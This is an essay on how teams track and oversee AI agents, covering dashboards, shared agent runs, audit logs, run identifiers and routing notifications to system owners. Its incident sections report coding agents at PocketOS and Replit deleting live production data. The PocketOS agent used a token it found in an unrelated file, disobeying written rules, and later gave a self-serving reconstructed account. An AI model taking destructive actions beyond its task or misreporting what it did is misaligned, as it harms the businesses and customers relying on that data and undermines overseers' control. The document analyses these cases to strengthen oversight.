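GitHub launched a similar dashboard for its Copilot agent in October 2025. According to GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks*, the dashboard shows the status of every task in one place and when Copilot needs an answer. Users can read the session log next to the changed files and give new instructions while the agent works.

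Mission control leaves more of the planning to the user than ParallelPilot does. GitHub's *How to orchestrate agents using mission control* advises people to run dependent tasks one after another and to watch for tasks that might change the same files. ParallelPilot looks for dependencies and possible file conflicts before the agents start.

The guide also lists signs that an agent is going wrong, such as changing files outside its task, "improving" things nobody asked for, or retrying an approach that has already failed. GitHub recommends stepping in early, since a correction after five minutes might prevent an hour of wasted work. But several of these signs appear only in the log or the diff, not in a status list, so a person with six agents has to open the right one at the right time.

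For finished work, GitHub suggests reviewing similar changes together, such as all the documentation and then all the code that connects to other programs. The reviewer then switches between subjects less often and can spot inconsistencies more easily. Reviewing in batches also fits the rule for notifications, because a finished task can often wait for the next review session, while an unanswered question keeps an agent idle.

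### Which states should a dashboard separate?

A dashboard is most useful if each label makes it clear what the person has to do next. Five states cover most cases.

| State | Evidence for it | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The log shows new steps | Nothing yet |
| Stalled | A step is taking much longer than usual, or the same failure keeps recurring | Find the cause, then redirect or stop the agent |
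| Needs input | The agent has asked a question and is waiting | Answer it |
| Says it is finished | The agent has reported that it is done | Check the work |
| Accepted by a person | Someone has approved this version | Nothing, unless the work changes |

ParallelPilot uses the same yellow status for inactivity, errors and questions, and adds a line of text to show which it is. With separate labels, someone with two free minutes could answer a question and leave an unexplained stall for later. *Sidekick* (2026) describes an interface for agents that operate a computer. Its colours show how much trouble each agent is having: green for smooth progress, yellow for minor errors, orange for accumulating problems and red for an agent that is stuck and paused. This helps people choose which agent to look at, but orange doesn't show whether the agent needs an answer or a new plan.

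Stalls are the hardest of the five to detect. One developer in Long and colleagues' interviews expected a deployment to take two or three minutes and investigated when it passed ten. A five-minute limit would have caught this, but it would also raise a false alarm for every test run that normally takes eight. An agent that keeps repeating a failed command is also stalled, but its log is full of activity, so software has to look for repetition as well as inactivity.

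Teams also need to separate work an agent reports as finished from work a person has accepted. When an agent in ParallelPilot reports that it has finished, its card turns green, but the task moves to "Done" only after the developer confirms the result. The shop's refund run on Tuesday evening would have been green even though the billing tests had never run. With a single "done" label, the manager could easily have mistaken the agent's report for an approved result.

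The record of each approval should include who gave it and which version they approved. If a scheduled agent rewrites one of the reply templates at two in the morning, the previous afternoon's approval no longer covers that template, and the dashboard should list the template for another check.

A growing list of tasks that are finished but not accepted is also a simple sign that someone is running too many agents. If the manager's agents finish eight tasks an hour and the manager can check five, the list grows by three every hour, and starting another agent would make it grow faster. This can happen even when no agent is stalled or waiting for an answer.

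## What do teammates see of an agent that someone else started?

A dashboard like ParallelPilot's serves the person who started the agents. That person also wrote the request, answered the agents' questions and knows roughly when to expect a result. In the online shop, the manager had all of this context on Tuesday afternoon. The other four teammates saw only the results, because the conversation with the agent took place in a window that only the manager could open.

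The lawyer would probably have noticed within seconds that the manager hadn't mentioned existing orders in the request, but couldn't see the request until after the policy had changed. Showing everyone everything would fix that but cause other problems, as groupware researchers found long before teams used AI agents.

### A window in the door

Erickson and Kellogg (2000), in *Social Translucence*, describe a door in their office building that opened from a stairwell into a hallway. Anyone who opened it quickly could hit a person on the other side. A sign that read "Please Open Slowly" did little good. A glass window would work better, for three reasons:

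- *Visibility*: people notice faces and movement more readily than a printed sign.
- *Awareness*: someone who sees a person behind the door opens it gently, because they have learned not to slam doors into people.
- *Accountability*: even someone who doesn't care about hurting others will open it slowly, because the person behind the door can see them too, and both know it.

In a building, people can usually tell when someone is watching them work, but software can remove that awareness. For example, a colleague may read an agent's session log without the person who started the session ever knowing.

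Software can notify an agent that a lawyer is editing a policy, but colleagues can hold only the requester accountable for what the agent does. To do so, they must be able to see who made the request, and the requester must know that they can see it. An audit log does little to make people careful if only an administrator opens it, and only after something has gone wrong.

Erickson and Kellogg chose the word "translucent" over "transparent" because people also need some things hidden. In an election, voters keep their choices private while the people who count the votes answer to everyone. Physical limits on what people can hear can also help a group. Thirty authors arranged the chapters of a book by laying them on the floor, where anyone could move any chapter. People who moved one usually explained why to whoever was standing nearby, and the group finished in half an hour. Everyone knew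 that nobody could hear the far side of the room, so they made allowances for people who moved a chapter while its author was out of earshot.

When an agent edits a policy, a billing system and eleven templates within minutes, no teammate is nearby to notice the changes. Software could partly make up for this by having the agent explain each edit where the affected person will see it. For example, the lawyer could read the explanation in the policy, and the engineer could read it in the pull request.

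### Privacy and disturbance

Hudson and Smith (1996), in *Techniques for Addressing Fundamental Privacy and Disruption Tradeoffs in Awareness Support Systems*, studied the video and audio links that some companies left running between offices. They described two trade-offs, one between awareness and privacy and the other between awareness and disruption. When people share more information from their workspaces, their colleagues can be more aware of them, but the people sharing have less privacy. Receiving more of this information also disturbs the colleagues' own work more.

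Their remedy was to choose carefully what to send. They replaced live video of people working at home with a still photograph of the empty room. Software darkened small squares of the photograph where the camera had detected movement, then slowly lightened them again. Colleagues could tell that someone had come in and sat down at the computer, but not what they were wearing. The software also turned speech into muffled, unintelligible noise.

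Hudson and Smith thought the trade-offs were fundamental "at some level", but Roecker and Magerkurth (2007) disagree. The shadowy photographs give Roecker and Magerkurth some support, since the images protect privacy with a fairly small loss of awareness.

When an agent does the work, the requester and anyone whose messages the agent reads could lose privacy, while everyone else could be disturbed. The equivalent of the shadowy photograph might be a line such as "An agent started by the manager is editing the refund policy", without the conversation behind it. The lawyer would know to take a look, and the manager's clumsy first attempts at the request would stay private. But the line wouldn't show whether the edit was right, or that a decision about existing orders was missing.

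Another approach is reciprocity, in which anyone who can see you is visible to you. Hudson and Smith warned that this can turn the equivalent of walking quietly down a corridor into the equivalent of running down it while talking loudly. If the manager got a notification whenever a colleague opened the session, people would be less inclined to look. A list of viewers that the manager can check would be less disruptive.

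### Agents inside a shared document

People who write together usually have to leave their document to use a chatbot, then bring the result back and tell the others about it. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, built an editor that keeps this work in front of the whole group. It has two new kinds of shared object:

- An *agent profile* describes an agent's role, expertise and skills in a form like a CV, with space for free notes. It also lists the tasks the agent has run and its reasons for commenting where it did.
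- A *task* is a saved instruction that people can assign to any agent. It runs when someone presses a button, or automatically, for example every five minutes or when everyone has gone offline.

Everyone in the group can see, use and edit all of these. The agents reply in comments beside the text, and people can tag an agent in their own comments. The agents never edit the text themselves, because earlier research found that co-writers may take an edit as criticism. A person has to insert and approve any suggestion.

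Thirty people in 14 groups used the editor for a week, either on a project of their own or on an essay about AI in daily life. Most were students or staff at a few universities. They created 39 agents, which all ran on GPT-4o mini, a weak model by the standards of late 2026.

The groups treated agent profiles as personal property, although the editor let anyone change them. One person said of a partner's agents, "I considered his agents to be him." Ten of the 11 changes to existing agents came from the agent's own creator. People said they knew what to expect from an agent they had made and didn't want to come back and find it different.

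People found it acceptable to use someone else's agent and to deal with its suggestions. The table shows where the accepted suggestions had appeared and how long afterward people accepted them.

| Where the suggestion appeared | Accepted | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| In reply to the person's own comment | 88 | 1.9 minutes |
| In reply to a teammate's comment | 48 | 59.6 minutes |
| In a comment the agent added during a task | 16 | 0.7 minutes |

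Almost a third of the accepted suggestions answered a teammate's request. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that suggestions left for others became shared "action items", which anyone in the group could deal with. The average wait was about an hour, or about 32 minutes without one suggestion that sat for nearly 23 hours.

The figure in the last row is small considering that agents added 376 comments while running tasks, four times as many as people wrote. Participants complained about comments all over the document and ignored some of them. This is Hudson and Smith's second trade-off, and it is also unfair because one person starts the task and the whole group gets the comments. Most participants preferred to ask for one thing in one place, and only seven of the 67 tasks had an automatic trigger. One participant thought an automatic task had produced nothing and found the result later. Another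 liked coming back to a recap that an agent had written while everyone was offline. Lehmann and colleagues suggest hiding document-wide suggestions until someone asks to step through them.

The study had no ordinary editor for comparison, and people have little reason to repair a partner's agent within a week. A team that depends on the same agents for a year might become less reluctant to edit their profiles, and those edits would then matter more. If the help-desk lead rewrote the instructions of an agent that the whole shop uses, the accountant's next request could turn out differently for no visible reason. A team's change history should therefore include changes to the agents' instructions.

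### Google's Team Agent

The writers in that study mostly decided when an agent would speak, but Google's "Team Agent" often acted without being asked. It had its own account in teams' chats, documents, code repositories and bug trackers, and more than 20 teams used it over five months. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people, 11 of them software engineers, from 11 of these teams.

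The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, which is a conflict of interest. The interviewers were researchers from the same company who joined after the agent was in use. They chose the participants, analysed the interviews and decided how to frame the paper. They also deliberately recruited people who disliked the agent. The developers supplied technical details and saw only the findings and anonymous quotations. The results are unflattering enough to suggest that this separation worked, although everyone had the same employer.

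Team Agent sometimes made teammates more aware of each other's work. When a technical lead asked it about a design document, it found one that had got lost in the chat after a colleague posted it a month earlier. The lead then approved the document.

Many of the problems, however, affected people who had not asked the agent for anything. In one team, the agent compared versions of documents, mistook the differences for contradictions and commented that things were wrong or out of date. Developers arrived the next day to a pile of notifications, which one participant said "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". The agent turned another team's informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, which an executive would not be the one to fix.

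Privacy also suffered in a less obvious way. One participant had left an unfinished poster in a shared team folder, counting on nobody looking at it yet. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant said it looked good, and the agent posted the link. A human colleague might have guessed from the conversation that the participant wasn't ready to share the poster. File permissions can't show whether an owner is ready for others to look, because they only record who may open a file.

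The agent also made human signals harder to read. People used emoji reactions to show that they had seen a message or dealt with it, and when the agent added reactions, people had to work out what those meant. One participant described a "bystander effect" on requests for help, in which colleagues saw the agent respond and said nothing because they assumed someone was handling the problem. A colleague's reaction or reply is useful because it normally means that a person has read the message. Chat software could preserve that meaning by showing agents' reactions separately and keeping a request marked as open until a person answers it or the asker is satisfied.

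Nobody had requested many of these actions, so colleagues had no requester to complain to. In the shop, the lawyer can at least ask the manager about the refund clause. An agent that acts unprompted needs a named person who is responsible for its settings and whom everyone on the team can find.

Some participants felt watched, particularly after the agent sent people private messages about the tone of what they had written. Teams could add "#NoAgent" to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it, but some people moved to chats without the agent, for example to discuss hiring. This also hides their conversation from colleagues who are not in those chats. One participant suspected that the team was using its shared chat less, though the researchers did not measure this. The 17 interviews, all at one technology company, cannot show how common these incidents were.

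### How products open a run to a group

Several products now run agents where a team already talks. Cursor's coding product became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Cursor's December announcement, *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work*, describes agents that anyone can start by tagging them in Slack, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, or the issue trackers Linear and Jira. The agent confirms what it is working on and posts live updates, and teammates can redirect it by replying. If it needs permission, it asks the right person and tells the channel what it is waiting for. This should reduce the bystander effect, because everyone can see who has to act.

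Before this change, an agent following a teammate's instructions used the access of whoever had started the session. A user objected to this in a forum thread, *Cursor Cloud Agent sessions are shared across users*, and argued that permission to view a session should be separate from permission to give it instructions. The company replied that the behavior was intentional. The new agents use the access of the person currently steering and credit the work to that person, so the billing engineer's name could end up on a change the manager asked for.

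Teammates can view or steer a run only if they have their own access to the repository it works in. This is a sensible rule for protecting code, but it means the shop's accountant, who has no such access, could follow only the chat thread. The agent's messages in the thread therefore have to make sense to people who can't see the run.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Slack, where each channel has one Claude and everyone in the channel can see and continue its work. Cat Wu, who heads product for Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier tools were "very single player". According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude posts a checklist for a long task and updates it by editing the same message. Slack doesn't notify people of edits, so colleagues can check progress in the thread without the updates interrupting everyone else, but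 the thread can look frozen while Claude is working. If someone presses the stop button, Claude posts that person's name.

For colleagues who see only an agent's results, a link back to the original request may be the most useful feature. Claude's pull requests link to the Slack thread they came from, according to Anthropic's page on agent identity. With such a link, the shop's billing engineer could have traced the changed number to the manager's request and seen that the request didn't mention existing orders.

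### Should runs be open or private?

Hudson and Smith valued the way people in an office overhear a conversation and join in with something useful. The e-commerce company Shopify designed its agent, River, to provide this benefit, so River works only in public Slack channels and declines private messages. In *Learning on the Shop floor*, a message to staff, Tobi Lütke (2026) describes a support engineer who watched a backend engineer use River to find the right log query and did the same the next day. More than 100 people follow Lütke's channel with River, where they add context and help with reviews.

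Lütke also reports that River's merge rate rose from 36% to 77% in two months without a change of model. Lütke attributes this to people watching where River got stuck and writing down the information it was missing. That is plausible, but the company had no private version of River to compare it with, and people may also have learned to give it more suitable tasks.

In a later 30-day period, Shopify's engineers counted 59,918 sessions in 5,170 channels. That is about 2,000 a day, far more than anyone could follow, but only about 12 a month in an average channel. The sessions' short length is a bigger obstacle than their number. The median session lasted 19 minutes, so a colleague who checks Slack once an hour will usually be too late to redirect the work.

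Working in the open also exposes requests that people haven't thought through. Lütke admits that asking for help feels different when the whole company can see the question. The usage figures don't include people who were too embarrassed to ask. River's users seem happier to work in the open than some of Team Agent's were, perhaps because River answers people who mention it, whereas Team Agent commented on conversations uninvited. But the account of River comes from the people who promote it, and the researchers who studied Team Agent sought out critics.

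If someone deletes a Slack message after Claude has read it, the message stays in the transcript that Anthropic keeps, along with other people's messages from the conversation. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have inactive sessions deleted automatically, after 30 days at the earliest.

*Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) proposes a compromise. Each person works out their ideas in a private space with their own agent, then deliberately submits the result to a shared space. There, a second agent suggests how the result fits with the group's work, a third records who contributed it, and colleagues can still reject it. Guan and Rieh have not tested the proposal with users. The table shows what a simplified version would mean for the refund change.

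| | Private run | Open run | Private draft, then open run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the manager's first attempts | The manager | The whole channel | The manager |
| Who sees the final request | The manager | The whole channel | The whole channel |
| Who sees progress and questions | The manager | The whole channel | The whole channel |
| When the lawyer can first object | After the policy changes | While the manager is working out the request | When the manager posts the request |

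The last column suits most work that changes something shared, though it loses part of what Shopify values. A new employee would see the manager's finished request but not the three bad versions before it. If the manager wondered about existing orders while drafting and then forgot them, nobody else would know.

An open request also does little good if the wrong people read it. Suppose each of the manager's four colleagues has a 20% chance of reading the thread before the agent finishes. There is a 59% chance that at least one of them reads it, but if only the lawyer would notice the missing decision, the chance that someone notices it is still 20%. The manager could raise that chance considerably by tagging the lawyer in the request, though this would interrupt the lawyer. If the manager only wants to know how many refunds the shop gave last month, the manager doesn't need to tag anyone,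 and the run can stay private.

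## How does a team learn what an agent did outside the shared workspace?

The manager can tag the lawyer in a request, but may not think to tag the help-desk lead, because the request doesn't mention reply templates. The agent found the templates itself, in the help desk's software, and neither the policy document nor the code repository shows that they changed. Cursors, highlights and diffs cover only one workspace, but an agent can work in any system it has a login for.

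For example, at 15:12 on Tuesday the agent replaces "30 days" with "14 days" in one of the eleven templates. The help-desk software saves the new text under helpdesk-bot without notifying anyone. At 17:40 a customer who paid 20 days ago asks for a refund, and someone on the help desk sends the template. The customer writes back that the shop's website promises 30 days, which it still does because the lawyer hasn't published the new policy yet. The help-desk lead reads the complaint at nine on Wednesday, almost 18 hours after the edit.

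Customer complaints are an unreliable way to learn that an agent has sent wrong replies. Suppose the help desk sends 40 wrong replies a day and one in 20 customers who receive them complains. On average, the shop gets its first complaint after 20 wrong replies, and there is a 13% chance that a whole day passes without one. Customers may never complain about mistakes in their favour, such as the twelfth template's "within a month".

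### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

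The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a login there didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the live database in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

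Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so PocketOS noticed quickly, though Crane doesn't say in the post what alerted PocketOS. The rental firms found out the next morning, when customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

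Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the token and the command but not on the backups. Crane believed that Railway stored the backups in the deleted volume and had lost them too. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Railway recovered the database, and SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that this took about an hour. PocketOS knew within minutes that the agent had deleted the database but didn't know that the data still existed, so some of Saturday's work may have been avoidable.

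Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab lists kinds with narrower access but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS didn't know what an agent holding that token could reach.

### A Swedish television season, October 2026

The second case began as an allegation about an AI agent, but the best available evidence is that no agent was involved. On 14 October the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an entire edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* was gone. According to the summary of that report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources alleged that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished material, and that the agent had deleted everything beyond recovery. The broadcaster,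 TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but didn't know of any AI involvement.

TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion, that a backup had failed and that AI had played no part (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. The first version of the story kept circulating, even alongside the correction. In *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, Prada (2026) gives TV4's explanation under the headline but then writes in the article that an AI agent wiped the season.

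TV4's finding deserves more weight than the allegation, because it followed an investigation and the allegation came from anonymous sources. But TV4 was investigating its own programme, and none of these reports cites a server log or says who found the files missing or how long after the deletion. A log entry with the account that deleted the files could have settled the question on the first day, unless editors and software shared one login.

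The cause affects what a team does next. A team that believed the first report would have restricted its agents without fixing the faulty backup.

### Three records of the same action

After an incident like these, a team may have up to three records to consult. Here is what each one can miss.

| Record | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | A description in ordinary language, often with reasons | Anything the model left out or got wrong |
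| The log of the software that runs the agent | Tool calls and the replies to them | Later effects, and changes made by other programs that the agent set off |
| The log of the system that changed | Changes to that system, with the account and the time | Who or what was using the account, and why |

The agent's own account is the easiest to read and the least reliable. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. Another reason for caution is that the rule the agent quotes forbids destructive git commands, but it deleted the volume with a request to Railway. The explanation may still be right, but it is a reconstruction, like any reason a model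 writes for its own edits.

An earlier case has the same weakness. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). When questioned afterwards, the agent said one reason was that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. A log could confirm the empty results, but not that the agent had panicked.

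The session log, kept by the software that runs the agent, is much better evidence of which commands the agent sent, but weaker evidence of what those commands did. Railway's deletion later affected how the backups appeared, and a log that ended with Railway's reply would not include that. The log can also be wrong if a reply gets lost. If the help desk saves a new template but its reply never arrives, the session log shows the edit as failed even though it succeeded.

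The changed system is in the best position to record its own state, but it can record only the information it receives. Abdelwahab explains that Railway treated the agent's request as it would one from an ordinary deployment script. The token identified an account, and nothing in the published command shows that an agent sent it. A system can even display its own state incorrectly, as PocketOS found with its backups.

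Disagreements between the records are useful because they point to a place to look. The table gives three that could arise in the shop.

| One record | Another record | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's account: "Updated all the reply templates" | Session log: 11 edits | Templates that the agent never opened |
| Session log: 11 successful edits | Help desk: 10 new texts | An edit that someone overwrote, or that the help desk accepted but didn't save |
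| Session log: 11 edits | Help desk: 14 edits by helpdesk-bot | The two other automations on that account, or a script the agent started |

Agreement between two records is weaker evidence when one was written from the other. An agent that writes its report from its session log will repeat any mistake in the log. The session log and the help desk's log come from separate programs, so when they match, the team can be fairly confident about what changed. But matching logs don't show that the work is complete, since both can list the same eleven edits while the twelfth template is still wrong.

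### What should one entry contain?

Many logs hold entries such as "template 7 updated by helpdesk-bot", which are accurate but nearly useless to the help-desk lead. A usable entry records the actor, the person it acted for, the action, the object, the state before and after, whether anyone can reverse the change, and who is affected. The next table shows these fields for the template and for PocketOS, with the PocketOS details taken from the two published accounts.

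| Field | Refund template | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 15:12 | Friday 24 April 2026, afternoon |
| Actor | The refund agent, using helpdesk-bot | Cursor's agent, using a token from the company's Railway account |
| On whose behalf | The manager | PocketOS, which had asked for work on staging but not for a deletion |
| Action | Edit | Delete |
| Object | Reply template 7, "How long do I have to return this?" | The storage volume with the live customer database |
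| State before | "You have 30 days" | Database in use |
| State after | "You have 14 days", in use at once | Database deleted, backups apparently unavailable |
| Reversible? | The template, yes. Replies already sent, no | Not by PocketOS. Railway later restored it |
| Who is affected | Help-desk staff, and customers with orders 15 to 30 days old | Rental firms and the people collecting cars |

Software can fill in the time, account, action and object automatically. It can usually save the old and new states too, though for a large database it would store a reference to a backup instead of a copy. The other fields take more work to fill in.

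Teams need object names translated into terms they understand. The PocketOS command identified the volume only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", so nobody could tell from the command that a business depended on it. Abdelwahab similarly points out that an agent can call a destructive function without any sign that a company depends on the storage it affects. If the owner has labelled the volume "live customer database", software can copy that label into every entry about it.

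Whether an action can be undone depends on how it is done as well as what it is. Until that week, someone who deleted a Railway volume in the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. An entry that contained only "volume deleted" would not show whether the deletion could be undone, which mattered most. For the template, the field should also cover the replies already sent, which nobody can take back.

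The last field is the hardest to automate because it describes people who may never use the system that changed. Each system's owner could keep a list of the obvious cases, which for the help desk might include "any customer who asks about refunds". Leaving the field blank is better than letting the agent guess, because a blank shows readers that the information is missing.

### How a run identifier joins the records

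The refund change left traces in three systems under three names. To put them together after the fact, someone has to match times, and this fails if another automation was also editing templates as helpdesk-bot at 15:12. A shared run identifier removes the guesswork. Programmers have long used the same idea to follow one web request through many services. It works in four steps:

1. The software that runs the agent creates a unique code when the manager submits the request, and stores it with the manager's name and the text of the request.
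2. It attaches the code to every tool call, including those by any sub-agents, which also get a code of their own.
3. The document editor, the repository and the help desk each save the code with the change.
4. Anyone who finds one change can search for its code and get the others.

The help-desk lead could then start from a strange template and find the manager's request, the policy edit and the unmerged billing code. All thirteen changes, not just the commit, would be fully traceable to the manager.

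Some systems have no place to store such a code. The software that runs the agent can instead save the revision number that the help desk returns after each edit, so that the agent's record refers to the help desk's. A shop can also give each run its own temporary login, which then identifies the run. This is a stronger identifier than an attached code because the changed system checks the login but may accept any code it receives.

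The PocketOS deletion shows how attaching a run code to an agent's changes can fail. The agent wrote its own command and sent it to Railway with a token it had found on the computer, so the command didn't pass through anything that would have added a code. A system can reduce this gap by refusing changes from agents' accounts unless they carry a valid run code, but that fails if the agent can use another login, such as an ordinary user's token left in a forgotten file.

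### GitLab's governance view

GitLab, a platform that stores code and manages its testing and release, has built part of such a record. Outside agents connect to GitLab through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents use other programs as tools. InfoQ's *GitLab 19.5 Makes Agentic Development a Governed Part of the DevOps Platform* (2026) reports that version 19.5, released in October 2026, made GitLab's MCP server generally available and expanded how outside agents can work with the platform.

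Version 19.6 followed on 19 November. According to *GitLab 19.6* (Cornelißen, 2026), every action an agent takes through the MCP server now creates an audit event recording who did what, to which resource and when. A label marks it as an MCP action, so readers can tell what a person clicked from what an agent did in that person's name. A governance page shows these events for the whole group of projects. Before version 19.6, teams had to rely on the logs of each agent's own software, which were often scattered across individual computers.

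This moves the record to the system that changed, where the agent's software can't omit or lose it. If the shop kept its billing code on GitLab, the engineer could see that an agent had altered the refund period even if the manager's laptop was switched off. However, an agent that found an ordinary access token and sent its own command, as the PocketOS agent did, would bypass the MCP server, so its change would presumably lack the label and look like a person's.

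A view of one platform also shows only what happens on that platform. Coding agents can already draw on Slack, Jira and the error monitor Sentry, and Software Engineering Daily's *GitLab and the Evolution of DevSecOps* (2026) notes that organisations lack common controls over what an agent may touch across such systems. The governance page could record the billing change in full but contain nothing about the templates. To cover both, the shop would have to send events from its document editor, repository and help desk to one place and link them by run identifier. It should test this with a harmless edit before it needs the record, because an empty log could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody switched logging on.

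### Why an audit log is not awareness

An audit log lets someone reconstruct events later. Cornelißen says an auditor or a works council, which represents employees in German companies, might want GitLab's log. They can wait a week for an answer, but the help-desk lead needs one sooner because the next customer may ask for a refund in a few minutes.

For awareness, the information has to reach someone who can act, early enough for them to notice it and respond before the harm becomes final. If the shop's 40 replies a day go out evenly over eight hours, one leaves every 12 minutes. A message that reaches the lead within five minutes can prevent nearly all of the wrong replies. If the lead reads the same facts in a log on Friday, it is too late to prevent any of Tuesday's.

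By this measure, PocketOS's problem was that it had no way to undo the deletion. The deletion took nine seconds and Crane reacted within ten minutes, which would have been soon enough if the API had allowed 48 hours to reverse it, as the dashboard did. Railway has since made API deletions reversible for 48 hours too, a change that would have helped PocketOS more than any faster alarm.

Requiring approval when an agent acts makes a team more aware of what it does than a log does. GitLab 19.1 introduced beta rules that let a team sort its Duo agents' tools into three groups: those that run silently, those that need a person's approval and those that are blocked. When an agent calls a tool that needs approval, GitLab shows the user a card for approving the action before it goes ahead, and records the decision. Previously, once a team had approved an agent for a project, the agent could use any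 of its tools without further review.

The card reaches the person using the agent, who may be the wrong person to ask. In the shop, the manager would see a similar card and decide whether the agent should edit eleven templates. The manager wants the refund period changed, and so would probably approve the edits. The lead, who knows that customers are still relying on the old policy, would never see the card.

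### Sending events to the people who own the affected systems

Software should therefore choose whom to notify based on what the agent changed. The shop needs a short list of owners, with the lawyer responsible for the policy, the engineer for billing, and the lead for the templates. The software can then group the thirteen edits by owner and send three messages instead of thirteen. The lead's message might read, "The agent changed the refund period in eleven templates to 14 days at 15:12 today, at the manager's request. Do you want to restore the old wording?"

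The accountant owns none of these systems but has to revise the refund forecast, so the list should also let people subscribe to events that affect them. A daily summary would be enough for the accountant, because the forecast can wait until morning. The lead needs the message immediately, because the templates are already in use.

Lists of owners go out of date when people change jobs, and some systems never had an owner. An event without a current owner should go to a named deputy rather than a whole channel, where everyone may assume someone else will respond. Software should also choose the recipient based on which system changed, not what the login was meant for. PocketOS thought of its token as the one for web domains. If Railway had sent a warning to whoever managed the domains, it might have reached someone who knew nothing about the database.

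Routing inside a company doesn't reach outsiders either. The people with the most at stake in the PocketOS deletion worked at rental firms, and on Saturday morning they needed to know which bookings were missing before customers reached the counter. A person should decide what to tell them, especially when the facts are uncertain, as they were about the backups. But the event record can help by listing outsiders among those affected, so that somebody remembers to call them.

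### Announcing what nobody can undo

For irreversible actions, even an immediate message comes too late, so the owner has to be told beforehand. The system that would carry out the action can send the owner an event record with the planned time, then wait before proceeding. This check has to be built into that system, because an agent may not follow its instructions. The PocketOS agent deleted the database despite written instructions against destructive commands.

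Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name is a weak check because an agent can do it as easily as a person can. Email is little better if the agent can read the owner's inbox. The confirmation has to come through something the agent can't access, such as the owner's phone.

Under Railway's 48-hour delay, a deletion needs no approval and becomes final unless somebody objects in time. This suits routine clean-up, where asking permission each time would be a nuisance, but it depends on someone noticing the deletion before the delay ends. A delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon. A company would notice the loss of its live database well before then, but it might not miss an archive of old contracts until Monday. For the delay to protect the archive, the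 owner has to get a message when it starts, and the delay should count only working days.

A delay after the action doesn't help when the action is sending a message outside the company. Suppose the refund agent also planned to email the customers who would lose refunds on the 900 orders. Once the emails go out, the shop can only apologize. Before sending them, the email system should show the lead and the lawyer the text, the number of recipients and the reason for choosing them. Either one might then ask why the shop was applying the new rule to existing orders.

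An agent can delete a temporary file without telling anyone if the system can confirm from the run identifier that the agent created the file during the same run, and that nothing else has used it. If agents had to announce every deletion, people would soon approve the announcements without reading them.

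## How can we measure whether people noticed what an agent changed?

Software can record that the help-desk lead received a message about the reply templates, opened it and approved the new wording, but the lead may still not know that the templates now promise 14 days. Finding out requires a test, and the right test depends on whether the lead was supposed to see a notice, notice the change, understand it or act on it.

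### Four things that studies mix up

Suppose a notice on Tuesday afternoon reads "11 templates changed". The lead might see it without knowing which words changed. They might notice "14 days" without realising that the new period covers last week's orders. Or they might understand all of this and do nothing because they assume the manager has settled it with the lawyer.

| What the person did | Suitable measure | Misleading substitute |
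|---|---|---|
| Saw a notice | Ask soon afterwards which messages arrived, or track where the person looked | A record that someone opened the message |
| Noticed a change | Ask the person to pick out changed passages from a mixture of changed and unchanged ones | A count of the changes they found |
| Understood it | Ask about consequences: "A customer paid 20 days ago. What happens after the merge?" | Asking how well they understand it |
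| Acted on it | Set a task that someone who knew about the change would do differently | Treating inaction as proof that they didn't notice |

Each failure needs a different remedy. A brighter notice won't help someone who saw the first one and misunderstood it.

The last row is the easiest to misread because people may notice a problem without reacting strongly. In one flight simulator, air traffic control failed to turn the crews towards the runway, although the crews could hear it correctly instructing the aircraft before and after them. They behaved as if they knew something was wrong, but they didn't react strongly because they were reluctant to assume that the controller had made a mistake. A help-desk lead may be just as reluctant to question the manager's refund rule.

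Many studies of agents don't use any of these measures. ParallelPilot's users rated how well they noticed agents that needed help, and Rasoi's users rated their confidence, but neither study checked the ratings against what people had noticed.

### Why do people miss changes they did not see happen?

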